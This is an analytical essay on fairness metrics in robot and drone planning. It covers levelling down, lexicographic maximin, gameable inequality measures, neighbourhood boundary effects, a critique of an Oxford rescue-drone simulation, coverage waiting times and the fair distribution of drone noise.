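*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures in machine learning produce milder versions of the same result. Some leave all the groups with worse results than before, while others close the gap by lowering results only for the groups that were ahead. It attributes this to "strict egalitarianism by default". If a metric measures only differences between groups, designers can satisfy it without helping anyone. Applying maximin to the chances of being reached avoids this problem, because staying at base scores 0 while N1 + N4 scores 20. Designers can therefore fix the metric, unless they value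 equality for its own sake.

Fairness can also be costly without levelling down, when the worse-off group gains but others lose more. Rahmattalabi and colleagues measure the loss as the price of fairness:

price of fairness = 1 − (best total under the fairness rule) / (best total without it)

In *Maximizing coverage while ensuring fairness*, Asudeh, Berger-Wolf and colleagues illustrate how a fairness requirement can reduce coverage, using a network of 10 points joined by 18 coloured lines. The points could represent possible sites for a service, and the lines could represent residents from three groups, with one colour for each group. A planner picks three points, and each point serves the lines that end there. The best choice serves 11 lines, but if the planner must serve equal numbers of each colour, it can serve at most 6, which is 45 per cent fewer.

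Part of this loss comes from requiring exact shares. The network has 3 red, 6 blue and 9 green lines. If the planner had to match those proportions instead, it would serve lines in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, so the total would be 6 or 12, and 12 is out of reach. Changing the target would not reduce the loss, but accepting a small deviation might. Requiring exact shares also makes planning harder. Asudeh and colleagues prove that even deciding whether an exactly fair choice exists is NP-complete, including when the sets of people don't overlap, as with neighbourhoods. If a fair choice exists and the planner can pick enough sets, one of their approximate methods serves on average at least 63 per cent of the best fair total, while limiting the imbalance between colours.

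Rahmattalabi and colleagues prove that, in some networks, requiring fairness can reduce the total number of people reached by a proportion arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. For example, suppose a drone can search either a town with 980 members of group A or a remote farm with 10 members of group A and all 10 members of group B. Under maximin, the drone goes to the farm and finds 20 people instead of 980. Rahmattalabi and colleagues add that such extreme cases do not represent the networks seen in practice.

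Small improvements in fairness often add little distance. In *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems*, Matl, Hartl and Vidal (2016) solved 60 small delivery problems exactly. In the plans with the lowest total distance, the longest tour was on average about twice as long as the shortest. After they set aside needlessly long plans, moving to the next plan on the Pareto front reduced the gap by around 40 per cent and increased the total distance by only about 2 per cent.

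A plan can keep total travel time low and still be unfair to some travellers. In *Towards Fair and Efficient Public Transportation*, Bullinger, Elkind and Latifian (2025) imagine a road with possible bus stops at positions 0, 1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 15, and enough money for six of them. Two travellers go from 0 to 15, and four others start at 1 and go to 4, 7, 10 and 13 respectively. The plan with the lowest total travel time omits the stop at 0. But under the paper's fairness rule, a third of the travellers have a claim to a third of the stops, and the two travelling from 0 to 15 would do better with just two stops, at 0 and 15.

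If riding costs half as much per unit as walking, the cheapest plan costs 31 in total. Restoring the stop at 0 and dropping the one at 4 satisfies the rule and costs 31.5. The two long-distance travellers each save 0.5 out of 8, but the traveller going from 1 to 4 now has to walk, which raises that traveller's cost from 1.5 to 3. Bullinger and colleagues also prove that whenever some plan satisfies the rule, at least one such plan cannot be improved for anyone without making someone else worse off. Their rule therefore never requires levelling down. It doesn't settle whether saving two travellers 6 per cent each justifies doubling another's cost, and neither would a more refined formula unless somebody built an answer into it.

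### When the worst-off group does equally badly

Maximin counts only the lowest value any group receives. Taking something away from a group therefore never raises a plan's score, but a plan can be worse for several groups and still get the same score.

In *A lexicographic maximin approach to the selective assessment routing problem*, Hakimifar, Hemmelmayr and Tricoire (2022) study teams that visit a sample of sites after a disaster to find out what different groups need. For each group, such as displaced people or host communities, they take all the sites where it is present and calculate the fraction that the teams visit. Their example has three teams, 12 sites and six groups.

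| Plan | Coverage of the six groups, from lowest to highest | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 1 | 7.30 |
| B | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1 | 7.33 |
| C | 0.75, 0.75, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7.48 |

Under maximin, B and C tie at 0.75, even though C covers two more groups completely. Lexicographic maximin breaks the tie by comparing the lowest values, then the second lowest, and so on until two values differ. C ranks higher because its third-lowest value is greater than B's. But C takes 2 per cent longer, so Hakimifar and colleagues keep both routes on the Pareto front and let the decision-maker choose between speed and coverage.

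This refinement is an improvement and requires little beyond some extra computing, but it does not help in the four-neighbourhood town. The routes N1 + N2, N1 + N4, N2 + N3 and N3 + N4 all have sorted chances of 20, 20, 80 and 80, so they still tie. The rule ignores which groups are at the bottom, even though that may be what matters. If the medicine is mainly for old people, N3 + N4 is the natural choice. If the town has a history of neglecting its minority, an operator might want to avoid any route that leaves young minority residents near the bottom.

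Lexicographic maximin also gives the worst off the same absolute priority as ordinary maximin. For workloads, where less is better, this means comparing the largest values first. Matl and colleagues compare four drivers with workloads of 20, 10, 10 and 10 to four with workloads of 19, 19, 11 and 1. Both versions of the rule favour the second set because its heaviest workload is one unit lighter, although another driver's workload has nearly doubled. Anyone who objects to this result disagrees with giving the worst off absolute priority, and needs a different principle.

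### Fairer on paper because everyone travels further

Inequality measures such as the range (the largest value minus the smallest), the standard deviation and the Gini coefficient have a more serious flaw. They can improve when a planner makes a short route longer. For example, four routes of 10, 9, 8 and 7 hours have a smaller range than four of 5, 4, 2 and 1, although every driver in the second set works less.

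Planners exploit this flaw when they optimise such measures. In one problem that Matl and colleagues solved, one plan for five vehicles has tours between 72.2 and 75.5 units long, and another has tours between 81.3 and 81.9. Every vehicle travels further in the second plan and the total distance is 10 per cent greater, but the range falls from 3.27 to 0.62, so the second plan counts as fairer.

Minimising total distance at the same time does not eliminate such plans, because a plan can stay on the Pareto front by being better on a single objective, and the longer plan has the smaller range. When Matl and colleagues measured inequality by the range, the standard deviation, the Gini coefficient or the average deviation from the mean, fewer than 15 per cent of the plans on the front across the 60 problems were free of this fault. Requiring each vehicle to take the shortest tour of its own customers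 left about 70 per cent of the plans faulty, because the planner could still assign customers to vehicles inefficiently.

A robot service could game its metric in the same way. If two districts wait 5 and 9 minutes for a robotaxi, the operator can close the gap by holding cars back until both wait 9. Matl and colleagues report that studies of deliveries with fixed time windows have found planners adding pointless waiting time for this reason. The rescue planner of Brandão and colleagues has the same weakness, because its fairness score depends only on each group's share of the people found. In their Oxford simulation, a strict 50/50 gender target left both men and women worse off.

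Choosing a better metric fully corrects this fault. Matl and colleagues recommend monotonic measures, which cannot improve when somebody's burden grows and nobody's shrinks. The length of the longest tour is one such measure, and so is its lexicographic version. With either measure, none of the plans on their fronts had the fault. Non-monotonic measures remain useful for describing a plan after the planner has chosen it, which is how Ferrara and colleagues use the Gini coefficient. They are also safer to optimise when the total is fixed, such as when drivers divide a set number of stops, because one driver's load can then fall only if another's rises.

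Designers still have to decide what to equalise. In *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing*, Matl, Hartl and Vidal (2018) found that the available trade-offs depend mainly on which resource the planner balances, and less on the formula for measuring inequality. A robot's planner could equalise visits, minutes of service or waiting time, for example, and a route that equalises one may leave the others very unequal.

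### Redrawing the neighbourhoods

Suppose the four neighbourhoods form a square, with N1 and N2 along the top and N4 and N3 below them. The robot visits N1 and N4, on the left. The route is even if the city compares the top half with the bottom half, since each gets one visit, but uneven if the city compares left with right, since the left gets both visits.

Boundaries can also distort fairness between people. If a planner has only averages for the left and right halves, it treats every neighbourhood as half young and half old. N1 + N2 then appears balanced by age, although 160 of the 200 people the robot reaches are young.

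Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) gives an example with 52 people, 54 per cent of whom receive a negative decision. In one small area the figure is 90 per cent, but an auditor who divides the map in only one way can miss it. The problem also allows manipulation. According to *B-Fair* (2026), researchers have steered a model towards a wide range of fairness results under different divisions of the map without making it less accurate. *Fair Spatial Indexing* (2023) proposes redrawing neighbourhoods so that predictions are equally reliable across them. This may be a sensible remedy when used honestly, but an operator could also redraw neighbourhoods just to get a good score.

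Testing many boundaries, or comparing households directly, makes such tricks harder. But an auditor still has to decide how large a gap counts as evidence of unfairness, since chance produces some gaps even in a fair system. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, examined this using simulated cities in which they knew whether the system was fair. When they used a threshold from another population, their audit wrongly flagged up to 21 per cent of fair systems, instead of the intended 5 per cent. Recalculating the threshold for each city reduced false alarms to between 3.4 and 6.2 per cent. However, the audit then detected only 22.4 per cent of the unfair systems, down from 27.4 per cent, so a pass would be weak evidence that a service is fair.

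Someone also has to decide which differences between places the audit should treat as legitimate. Jafta and colleagues argue that an insurer may charge more for flood cover where floods are likely, but that a lender should not rate someone lower for living in a poor neighbourhood. They want regulators to settle such questions before anyone looks at the results, because people who decide afterwards could choose whatever gives the verdict they want. A long wait for a robot at a remote farm might seem a legitimate effect of distance, but it seems less so if the operator could have put the depot closer.

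## The Oxford rescue-drone simulation

Brandão and colleagues measured how much a rescue drone would favour young people if its base were in the middle of a student district. In their hypothetical mission, a drone leaves the fire station on Rewley Road in central Oxford after a disaster such as an earthquake, looks for people who need rescue or supplies, and returns to recharge. It would make several trips, but the simulation covers only one.

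The map comes from the 2011 census by the Office for National Statistics. Brandão and colleagues chose population density, age, ethnicity and gender from more than 400 variables. The simulated drone finds the people whom the census places in each cell on its path.

Their baseline is a simple planner that searches thoroughly around the base because many people live there. The planner covers a square of 400 cells, or about one square kilometre. Each cell is therefore about 50 metres across, and the drone would have to fly about 20 kilometres to visit them all.

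### Where the students live

The ages of Oxford's residents vary sharply between districts. The table gives figures for three of the city's 24 wards and for the whole city. Holywell and Carfax are in the centre, and Wolvercote is on the northern edge. The ward figures come from Fransham (2012), *Population by ward, 2011 Census*, and the city figures come from Oxford City Council's *Oxford and UK population by gender and age, 2011 Census*.

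| | Aged 20–24 | Under 15 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holywell | 53.5% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Carfax | 41.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Wolvercote | 3.6% | 16.5% | 19.3% |
| Whole city | 14.9% | 15.6% | 11.0% |

Holywell had 5,425 residents, of whom 47 were 65 or older. A drone that stays in the centre will find mostly students.

Most residents of both the centre and the city as a whole were "white English", but the baseline found disproportionately many people in the "white other" and "Chinese" ethnic categories. The centre-first search therefore favoured some minorities, although Oxford also has neighbourhoods further out with a higher concentration of minority residents. Grouping all minorities together could hide these differences.

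### Fewer students without fewer people

More than half of the people the baseline found were aged 20–24. Brandão and colleagues also ran their own planner, which searches for the best trade-offs between the number of people found and the distance from demographic parity. On its paths, between 17 and 22 per cent of the people found were aged 20–24.

These shares imply the following chances of being found:

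| Path | Share aged 20–24 among those found | Their chance of being found, relative to everyone else's |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | over 50% | at least 5.7 times as high |
| Fairness-aware, highest share | 22% | 1.6 times as high |
| Fairness-aware, lowest share | 17% | 1.2 times as high |
| Exact parity | 14.9% | equal |

One of Brandão and colleagues' fairness-aware paths was much fairer than the baseline and also found slightly more people. It passed through crowded areas in several parts of the city, some with mainly younger residents and others with mainly older ones, instead of staying near the fire station.

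Moving further along the Pareto front towards parity reduced the number of people found, because older residents lived farther from the centre and were more spread out. No path achieved exact parity. Brandão and colleagues explain that it would take extreme luck for part of the city to match the whole exactly, and that their search could not examine every possible path. This matters little in practice, since a path on which 17 per cent of those found are aged 20–24 is already close to parity.

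### How much the fairness objective contributed

The drop from over 50 per cent to 22 per cent may have little to do with fairness. One end of a Pareto front is the path that finds the most people, and a planner with no fairness objective would choose the same path if the search were perfect. In Oxford, at most 22 per cent of the people found on that path were aged 20–24, so most of the improvement over the baseline could have come from searching the whole city for crowded areas instead of staying near the base.

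The search was not perfect, so this is only a likely explanation. A planner that maximised only the number of people found might have chosen an even more crowded path with more students on it. Running the same search without the fairness objective would settle the question, but Brandão and colleagues report no such run. Their comparison does show that a plausible rule of thumb, "search near the base first", can be very unfair. It is weaker evidence that a planner that efficiently maximises the number of people found would also be very unfair.

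The comparison also depends on how far the drone flies. Brandão and colleagues say it must return after a maximum distance, but they don't state that distance or the length of any path. If the fairness-aware paths were longer than the baseline, the extra distance could explain why the drone found slightly more people on them.

The number of people found also looks wrong. The highest count for any path was about 33,000, and the baseline's was slightly lower. If more than half of those people were aged 20–24, around 16,000 people of that age would have to be in one square kilometre. According to Fransham's figures, the ten wards with the most residents aged 20–24 had only 15,902 of them in total, so 33,000 can't be a count of different people.

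The program may have given every cell too many residents. If it inflated all the cells equally, the percentages would still be right. It may also have counted the same residents again each time the drone returned to their cell, as the printed formula allows. Then the search would have favoured paths that kept crossing crowded streets, and the fairness-aware path may not have found more people than the baseline. The baseline has no obvious reason to cross its cells repeatedly, so repeated counting probably isn't the whole explanation.

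### The proxy objective

In another experiment, Brandão and colleagues tested the proxy objective that adds up the imbalance in each cell. They used the same evolutionary search, so that any difference would come from the objective and not the search method. They therefore tested the objective that a standard planner such as A* would minimise, but not A* itself.

With the proxy, the distance from parity was twice as large, and the drone again found too many young people. The highest number of people found was similar, around 33,000. Brandão and colleagues accept that a decision-maker might reasonably tolerate this much unfairness in return for a planner with guarantees, but they worry that in another city the proxy could do more damage without anyone noticing.

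The published age distributions for this comparison come from the path with the most people on each front. The fairness measure only breaks ties at that end of the front, so a perfect search would have found the same path both times, and some of the difference must come from the search. But the proxy's tendency to avoid segregated neighbourhoods follows from the arithmetic and does not depend on this experiment.

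### Equal numbers from every category

Brandão and colleagues also tried a stricter target than parity, which was to find equal numbers of people from every census category. The planner greatly reduced the share of the largest groups but never came close to the target. The smallest distances from it, 0.46 for age and 0.7 for ethnicity, are far from zero, though the error in the printed formula makes them hard to interpret exactly.

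This is because some categories are much larger than others. In 2011, 64 per cent of Oxford's residents were White British. Suppose a city has ten ethnic categories and only 50 people in the smallest. Even if the drone found all 50, it could find at most 500 people in total while keeping the numbers equal, and finding anyone else would make the result "less fair".

The target also depends on how the census defines its categories. One age category covers only ages 16 and 17, while another runs from 75 to 84. Finding equal numbers of people in both would require finding five times as many per year of age in the younger category. The ethnicity data divide white residents into British, Irish, Gypsy and other, so they make up four categories instead of one. Brandão and colleagues acknowledge that the categories are arbitrary and that they do not know why the census uses these age bands.

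Demographic parity is less sensitive to this problem. Splitting a category in two leaves the combined target unchanged, because the target for each half is its share of the population. A path that achieves parity for the detailed categories also achieves it for the merged ones. If the target is instead an equal number of people from each category, splitting a group increases the number of its members that the drone is supposed to find.

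### The gender experiment

When the planner's target was 50 per cent men and 50 per cent women, the drone found fewer men and fewer women than when the planner aimed for demographic parity. Brandão and colleagues conclude that a fairness rule can be counterproductive, because this one made both groups worse off for the sake of equality.

The conclusion is sound as a general warning, but this experiment is poor evidence for it. Oxford City Council's figures for 2011 show 75,300 males and 76,600 females, so parity means that 49.6 per cent of the people found are men. The two targets differ by about four men per 1,000 people found. Such a small change is unlikely to force the drone to miss many people.

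Brandão and colleagues again compare the paths with the most people on each front. A perfect search would have found the same number of people under both targets, so it could not have found both fewer men and fewer women under one of them. The difference must therefore come from the imperfect search. The gender target may have influenced which paths the program explored, but chance could have produced the same result, because the program starts with random waypoints. Repeating both searches many times would show whether the 50/50 target is reliably worse.

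Levelling down is still a risk with a metric based only on shares, but this follows from the formula, and the Oxford gender result provides little further evidence of it.

### Bias left in place and bias created

Brandão and colleagues also planned a path meant to be fair by ethnicity and then checked the age and gender of the people found. Both were still skewed. The researchers infer that users may discover only later which characteristics matter, and that optimising for one "may introduce new biases" in others.

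Bias remained after the planner optimised for ethnicity, but the experiment does not show that the planner created any of it. Brandão and colleagues give no age or gender distribution for a comparable baseline path, planned without the ethnicity objective, so the age skew could have grown, shrunk or stayed the same. For example, the new path could still over-represent people aged 20–24, but much less than the baseline did.

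Optimising for fairness on one attribute can in principle create bias on another. In the town with four neighbourhoods, N1 + N3 is balanced by age but reaches nobody from the minority. A planner that optimises only for ethnicity may switch to N1 + N2, which reaches four times as many young people as old and so leaves old residents worse off.

Whether the age bias was left over or created affects how strongly the Oxford result supports the view that fair planning takes more than optimising a metric. Leftover bias would show only that a metric covers the characteristics someone put into it, which few people would dispute. Created bias would be more serious, because old residents would have been better off if the planner had ignored fairness. To find out which occurred, a researcher could plan paths of equal length with and without the ethnicity objective, repeat each search many times, and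 compare the ages of the people found.

### A map of where people live

The census records where people usually live, but a disaster may strike when they are somewhere else. ONS (2013) also published a "workday population" for the 2011 census, which counts workers where they work and everyone else at home. By this measure, the City of London had 56 times its resident population, and Westminster nearly three times. Brandão and colleagues' paths are therefore better suited to an earthquake at night than one during working hours.

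In Oxford, the season matters too, because the census counts students at their term-time address. According to Oxford City Council, the city's population in 2021 was 11 per cent smaller outside term. Most of the decrease was among people aged 18 to 22, and the number of 19-year-olds fell by 68 per cent for women and 62 per cent for men. In August, a drone searching the centre would therefore find far fewer students than the simulation suggests. A planner using term-time data might also include students who had gone home, so that the drone found too few young people for parity.

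Other young people might be there instead, since Oxford has language schools and visiting students. Fransham notes that the census figures leave out people who live in the city for less than a year, so the planner would have no data on these visitors, even though a drone could find them.

Some of the data are also out of date. Oxford City Council's *Census 2021* puts the population at 162,100, up 10,200 from 2011. The council also reports that White British residents made up 54 per cent of the city in 2021, down from 64 per cent. A drone following a path that matched the old ethnic distribution would now find too many White British people. The age pattern probably persists, since the number of full-time students rose by more than 6,000 between the two censuses and most of the increase was in halls of residence.

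Using newer estimates doesn't always help. In 2020, the ONS estimated Oxford's population at 151,600, over 10,000 below the 2021 census figure. The council thinks the ONS had overestimated how many people in their twenties were leaving. If so, a planner relying on the newer estimate would have undercounted roughly the age group that dominates the centre.

The simulation also leaves out the disaster itself. An earthquake damages some buildings more than others, and a drone may fail to notice people under rubble. If old terraces collapsed while modern halls of residence stayed standing, the number of residents in each cell would be a poor guide to where people needed help.

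The results come from a single city with a single base. In 2021, Oxford had a higher proportion of full-time students among its adults than anywhere else in England and Wales. The drone also starts in the part of the city where the age distribution is most extreme. The same rule of searching nearby first would have favoured older people if the base had been in Wolvercote. The study shows that a large bias is possible, but we can't use it to estimate how large the bias would be in a typical city.

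### Parity or most at risk first

Even with perfect data, parity by age may be the wrong aim for a rescue. Brandão and colleagues criticise the baseline for neglecting the people most at risk, since the students in the centre could probably survive longer without help. But the planner in their main experiment aims for demographic parity, which takes no account of risk. They present parity as an assumption that the system's designers might make to compensate for age segregation.

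A fairer path should find more children and older people than the baseline does. In Oxford, parity happens to require this too, because the baseline finds too few of them even by that standard. But parity also determines when the planner stops. On a path through only Holywell and Wolvercote, the drone would have to find about 225 of every 1,000 people in Holywell to include enough 20–24-year-olds. If the base were in Wolvercote, a planner optimising for parity would send the drone away from older residents to look for students.

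Suppose a drone has time to find either 2,000 people in a district with Holywell's age distribution or 1,000 in a district with Wolvercote's. If the rescue team treats everyone under 15 or over 64 as being at higher risk, the choice looks like this:

| | Higher risk | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holywell's ages | 41 | 1,959 | 2,000 |
| Wolvercote's ages | 358 | 642 | 1,000 |

By going to the second district, the drone finds 317 more people at higher risk and 1,317 fewer others. The team should choose that district if finding one person at higher risk is worth more than finding about 4.2 others. Age parity can't help them judge this, because it counts both an excess of students and an excess of children as departures from the target.

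An objective based on risk would also be easier to optimise. If the planner weights each person by their risk and the drone does not search the same cell twice, the reward for a path is the sum of the rewards for its cells, so existing methods for the orienteering problem would apply.

A target distribution with more older people, such as Brandão and colleagues' 20-to-80 ratio of younger to older, is less promising. If "older" means 65 and over, no ward in Oxford comes close to 80 per cent. The highest share is 19.3 per cent, in Wolvercote. A few streets with care homes might come close, but the drone would have to miss almost everybody else. It is more sensible to count the people at risk whom the drone finds than to require that they make up most of the total.

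There are still reasons to want parity. Age is a crude measure of risk. For example, a student trapped in a collapsed building needs help more urgently than a healthy pensioner whose house is undamaged. In the first hours, rescuers may not know who is at risk. A relief agency may want to show that it favours no group, particularly in a divided society where people suspect it of taking sides. Brandão and colleagues make this last argument for avoiding discrimination in general, but it is much more persuasive for ethnicity than for age, because few people would accuse a rescue team of taking sides if it searched for children first.

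A team could combine the two aims by giving priority to people at risk and requiring ethnic parity among them. It would need to measure parity against the ethnic distribution of the at-risk group rather than that of the whole city. Suppose the group is people over 75, and 90 per cent of them are white, compared with 70 per cent of all residents. A drone that found every person over 75 and nobody else would fail a test of parity with the whole city. Measuring parity among people over 75 requires census counts that combine age and ethnicity.

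### Later work

Nobody appears to have replicated the Oxford simulation, although its main inputs are public. The closest extension is *Fair path planning for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles (UAVs) in emergency response missions* (Pardo González, 2023), an undergraduate thesis from the Universidad de los Andes in Colombia. It also plans for two objectives, the number of people covered and the fairness of that coverage, but it focuses on helping the most vulnerable, which is closer to rescue ethics than age parity is.

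Pardo González also used different methods, planning the initial routes with column generation, a way of solving large routing problems that starts with a few candidate routes and adds others that could improve the plan. The drone then uses Q-learning, a form of learning by trial and error, to decide how to respond when it discovers survivors who were not in the original plan. It ranks them by vulnerability, and the simulation includes randomness to represent the uncertainty of an emergency. The Oxford drone follows a fixed path no matter whom it finds. Because the thesis changes both the aim and the method, its results cannot confirm or refute the Oxford percentages.

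Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in *Fair UAV Emergency Supply Deployment Based on an Improved Genetic Algorithm*, where drones deliver emergency supplies to several disaster sites. Their planner accounts for fairness, cost and efficiency, as well as changes in a drone's energy consumption during the mission. Brandão also continued this line of work, and King's College London's *Bias, Fairness & Ethics* lists a 2021 paper on coverage planning, *Socially Fair Coverage*.

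## Simulations of search order, drone noise and robotaxi delay

In the Oxford simulation, the drone returned to base before it had searched the whole city. A coverage robot continues until it has reached everyone, so fairness depends on who waits longest. Brandão (2021) simulated coverage robots in *Socially Fair Coverage* and found that classical algorithms favour some social groups when groups live in different places, especially if the algorithms minimise average waiting time.

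### Who waits while a robot covers an area

To keep the average wait short, a robot should start where it can reach the most people per minute. Suppose a town has three central blocks (C), each with 100 younger and 20 older residents, and three outer blocks (O), each with 20 younger and 60 older residents. A rescue robot takes 10 minutes to search a block, and people wait until it has finished theirs. If moving between blocks takes no time, three possible orders compare as follows:

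| Order | Average wait, younger | Average wait, older | Average wait, everyone | Younger and older residents reached after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C C O O O | 25 min | 42.5 min | 32 min | 83% and 25% |
| C O C O C O | 31.7 min | 37.5 min | 34 min | 61% and 42% |
| C O O C C O | 33.9 min | 35.8 min | 34.7 min | 39% and 58% |

Searching the centre first gives the lowest possible average wait, but older residents wait 17.5 minutes longer than younger ones. If the robot breaks down after half an hour, it will have missed three-quarters of the older residents.

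Brandão's method minimises cumulative unfairness at all points in time, not just at the end of the mission. One way to measure this is to take the gap between the percentages of younger and older residents reached so far, and add it up minute by minute. This running total is closely related to waiting times. If F(t) is the share of a group that the robot has reached by time t, and the mission lasts until T, the group's average wait is

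W = ∫₀ᵀ (1 − F(t)) dt.

The difference between two groups' average waits is therefore the area between their curves, provided one group stays ahead throughout. When the robot searches the centre first, the gap between the curves grows to 58 percentage points after 30 minutes and then closes, and the area is exactly 17.5 minutes.

If the lead switches during the mission, early and late gaps cancel out in the average waits but still add to cumulative unfairness. The second and third orders in the table have the same cumulative gap of 5.8 minutes, although the average waits are much closer in the third. The cumulative measure is more useful if the mission might end early, because the robot may not get to reverse a lead as planned.

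Brandão reports that the new method computes plans 200 times faster than existing evolutionary algorithms. At that ratio, a plan that took ten minutes to compute would take three seconds, so a rescue team could replan whenever it found a blocked road. The robot also covered the area faster overall, while keeping waiting times and the pace of coverage similar across several social groups.

There is still a trade-off between fairness and average wait. A better method can outperform an evolutionary algorithm on both speed and fairness, but in the example, every order that mixes the districts has a longer average wait than the minimum possible.

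Travel time worsens the trade-off. If crossing between the two districts takes five minutes, older residents wait 51 minutes on average under the alternating order C O C O C O, compared with 46 when the robot searches the centre first. Younger residents wait 43 minutes instead of 26. The cumulative gap still falls from 20 minutes to 9, so this is levelling down again. Minimising the longer of the two average waits avoids levelling down. It selects C O O C C O, which shortens older residents' average wait by 2.5 minutes and lengthens younger residents' by 15, compared with searching the centre first.

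### Noise hotspots far from the warehouse

In *Noise and Environmental Justice in Drone Fleet Delivery Paths*, Zhou and Brandão (2023) simulated drone fleets delivering food and parcels, and used real population data to study where the noise would fall. Noise increased rapidly with fleet size. Hotspots loud enough to annoy people and interfere with their activities extended far beyond the warehouses and charging stations. A city that regulated noise only in the streets around each warehouse would therefore miss many of the people affected.

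Drone fleets may soon be very large. McNabb (2026), in *Zipline Proposes Up to 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries in Arizona*, describes a plan for 24-hour operations that would average 90 deliveries a minute at full volume. If all flights are equally loud at a given spot, doubling their number raises the average sound level there by 3 decibels, and ten times as many flights raise it by 10. A common American measure of aircraft noise adds 10 decibels to each flight between 10 pm and 7 am, so one night flight counts as much as ten day flights.

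Zhou and Brandão propose an algorithm that balances drone noise across the city, and it did so in their simulation. They also discuss the limits of purely technical approaches and argue that careless development and regulation of drone fleets can reinforce the disadvantages of poor and marginalised communities.

Spreading drone noise evenly can still be unfair. If every district gets the same number of flights, a district beside a motorway whose residents rarely order deliveries hears as many drones as the others, on top of the traffic, and benefits less. *Certified Learning-Enabled Noise-Aware Motion Planning for Urban Air Mobility* (2025) raises a similar concern about air taxis, whose noise burdens communities more heavily when they cannot use the service. To compensate such a district, a planner would have to give it less than an equal share of flights, and would therefore score worse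 on a metric that compares drone noise between districts.

### Sending flights over places that are already loud

Some planners would give the district beside the motorway more flights because the traffic noise hides part of the sound of the aircraft, an effect engineers call ambient noise masking. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-Aware and Equitable Urban Air Traffic Management*, used masking to plan air-taxi traffic between 19 landing sites in Austin, Texas. Their planner could also limit the number of flights or make them cruise higher, though cruising at 3,000 feet instead of 1,000 used 15 to 37 per cent more energy.

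Gao and colleagues include fairness by limiting how far aircraft noise may rise above the background level in each of 292 census tracts and trying to share the increase equitably. But if a passing aircraft is no louder than a tract's background, their model counts its noise there as zero. A flight that registers 60 decibels therefore counts in a suburb with a background of 50 decibels but not in a city district with a background of 65 decibels.

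*Noise-Aware Fleet Scheduling for On-Demand Urban Air Mobility with Alternative Flight Paths* (2026) applies a smoother version of the same idea to Stockholm. If an aircraft's sound level at some spot is L and the background level is B, the increase is

10 log₁₀(1 + 10^((L − B)/10)).

For an aircraft that reaches 55 decibels at the ground, this gives:

| Background | Total with the aircraft | Increase |
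|---|---|---|
| 45 dB | 55.4 dB | 10.4 dB |
| 55 dB | 58.0 dB | 3.0 dB |
| 65 dB | 65.4 dB | 0.4 dB |

Suppose a planner has to choose between a street at 45 decibels and one at 65. If it minimises the largest increase, it sends the aircraft over the loud street. If it minimises the highest total, it sends the aircraft over the quiet street, so that nobody's level goes above 65. Both rules protect the worst-off street, but the first judges that by the noise the aircraft adds and the second by all the noise residents live with.

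The case for masking is that people on the loud street would barely notice the change, while those on the quiet street certainly would. Gao and colleagues cite estimates that widespread complaints begin when aircraft noise is about 10 decibels above the background. The case against it is that traffic noise already disturbs sleep and is associated with heart disease, and that the more traffic a city has routed through a district, the more likely masking is to put the next source of noise there too. If the aircraft is inaudible above the traffic, the first argument seems stronger to most people who have to choose a flight path. But it is hard to judge this from average decibels, because drones make high-pitched tones that people find more annoying than road noise at the same level.

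Masking also works less reliably than the formula suggests. Feng and Kang (2026), in *Low-altitude aircraft will reshape noise exposure across global cities*, simulated the same flights at a height of 100 metres over ten city districts, each two kilometres square. In their busiest scenarios, the share of outdoor space where noise rose by more than 3 decibels, a change people can usually hear, varied widely:

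| District in | Delivery drones | Air taxis | Distance at which the air-taxi effect faded |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1.32% | 3.95% | 315 m |
| New York | 0.83% | 2.16% | 360 m |
| Santiago | 0.07% | 5.50% | 330 m |
| Tokyo | 0.03% | 0.21% | 75 m |

Noise in Tokyo changed little because road noise already dominated there. In London and New York, however, air taxis raised the noise by more than 20 decibels in some courtyards, where buildings blocked street noise but not noise from above. Feng and Kang conclude that flying along busy roads isn't enough, because some of the quietest places in a city are directly behind the buildings on those roads.

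Two homes at the same address can also have very different noise levels. In one building in Shenzhen, the loudest point on one side was 76.6 decibels, while the loudest on the adjacent side was 69.3. Upper floors near the height of the drone route can be louder than both the street and the floors above. A planner that balances average noise between census tracts will miss these differences, just as averages for half a town can hide differences between neighbourhoods.

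The simulation leaves out take-off, landing and hovering, so it probably understates the noise near depots and customers. It also measures noise by place, not by social group. Delivery drones alone had a small effect, noticeably increasing noise in at most 1.32 per cent of the outdoor area in any of the ten districts. The worry about courtyards mostly concerns passenger aircraft.

### Rivers, railways and the people next to them

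Few people live on a river or a railway line, so these look like good places for drones to fly. Ding and Balakrishnan (2026) tested this idea in *Enabling Equitable Access to Advanced Air Mobility Services*, using the example of drones that would fly ahead of fire crews in Detroit to inspect an incident. They applied a discount factor to distance flown along rivers and railways. With a factor of 0.3, the planner counts a kilometre along the river as 300 metres, and with a factor of 0 it doesn't count that distance at all.

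The drones flew from five of the city's 39 fire stations to 1,000 places where crews had gone in 2024. Ding and Balakrishnan compared the calculated flight times with the crews' actual response times:

| Discount factor | Median change in response time | Incidents where the drone was slower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no preference) | −30.2% | 26.6% |
| 0.7 | −29.6% | 26.7% |
| 0.3 | −27.7% | 31.0% |
| 0 | −18.3% | 40.9% |

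A moderate preference adds almost no delay, while an extreme one makes the drone slower than the fire engine at two in five addresses. These figures assume that a charged drone is always available, so they are better for comparing the discount factors than for predicting a real service's performance.

The more strongly the planner preferred rivers and railways, the more the flights bunched together. They were dense along the preferred lines, as intended, but also around the fire stations and near no-fly zones. Ding and Balakrishnan warn that the links to and between the preferred lines could become crowded too. People live in those places, so a regulator who required such routes could lower the average noise exposure in a city but raise it on a few streets. Ding and Balakrishnan do not estimate how much noise would reach each neighbourhood, so the size of this effect is unknown.

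### Which exposure to count

A fairness metric for noise needs a definition of who is exposed, and the result can depend heavily on that definition. Baena, Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring UAM Social and Environmental Impact*, simulated parcel drones over part of Madrid and used mobile-phone data to estimate how many people were outdoors at each time of day. They multiplied the number of people exposed by the number of seconds the noise stayed above a threshold.

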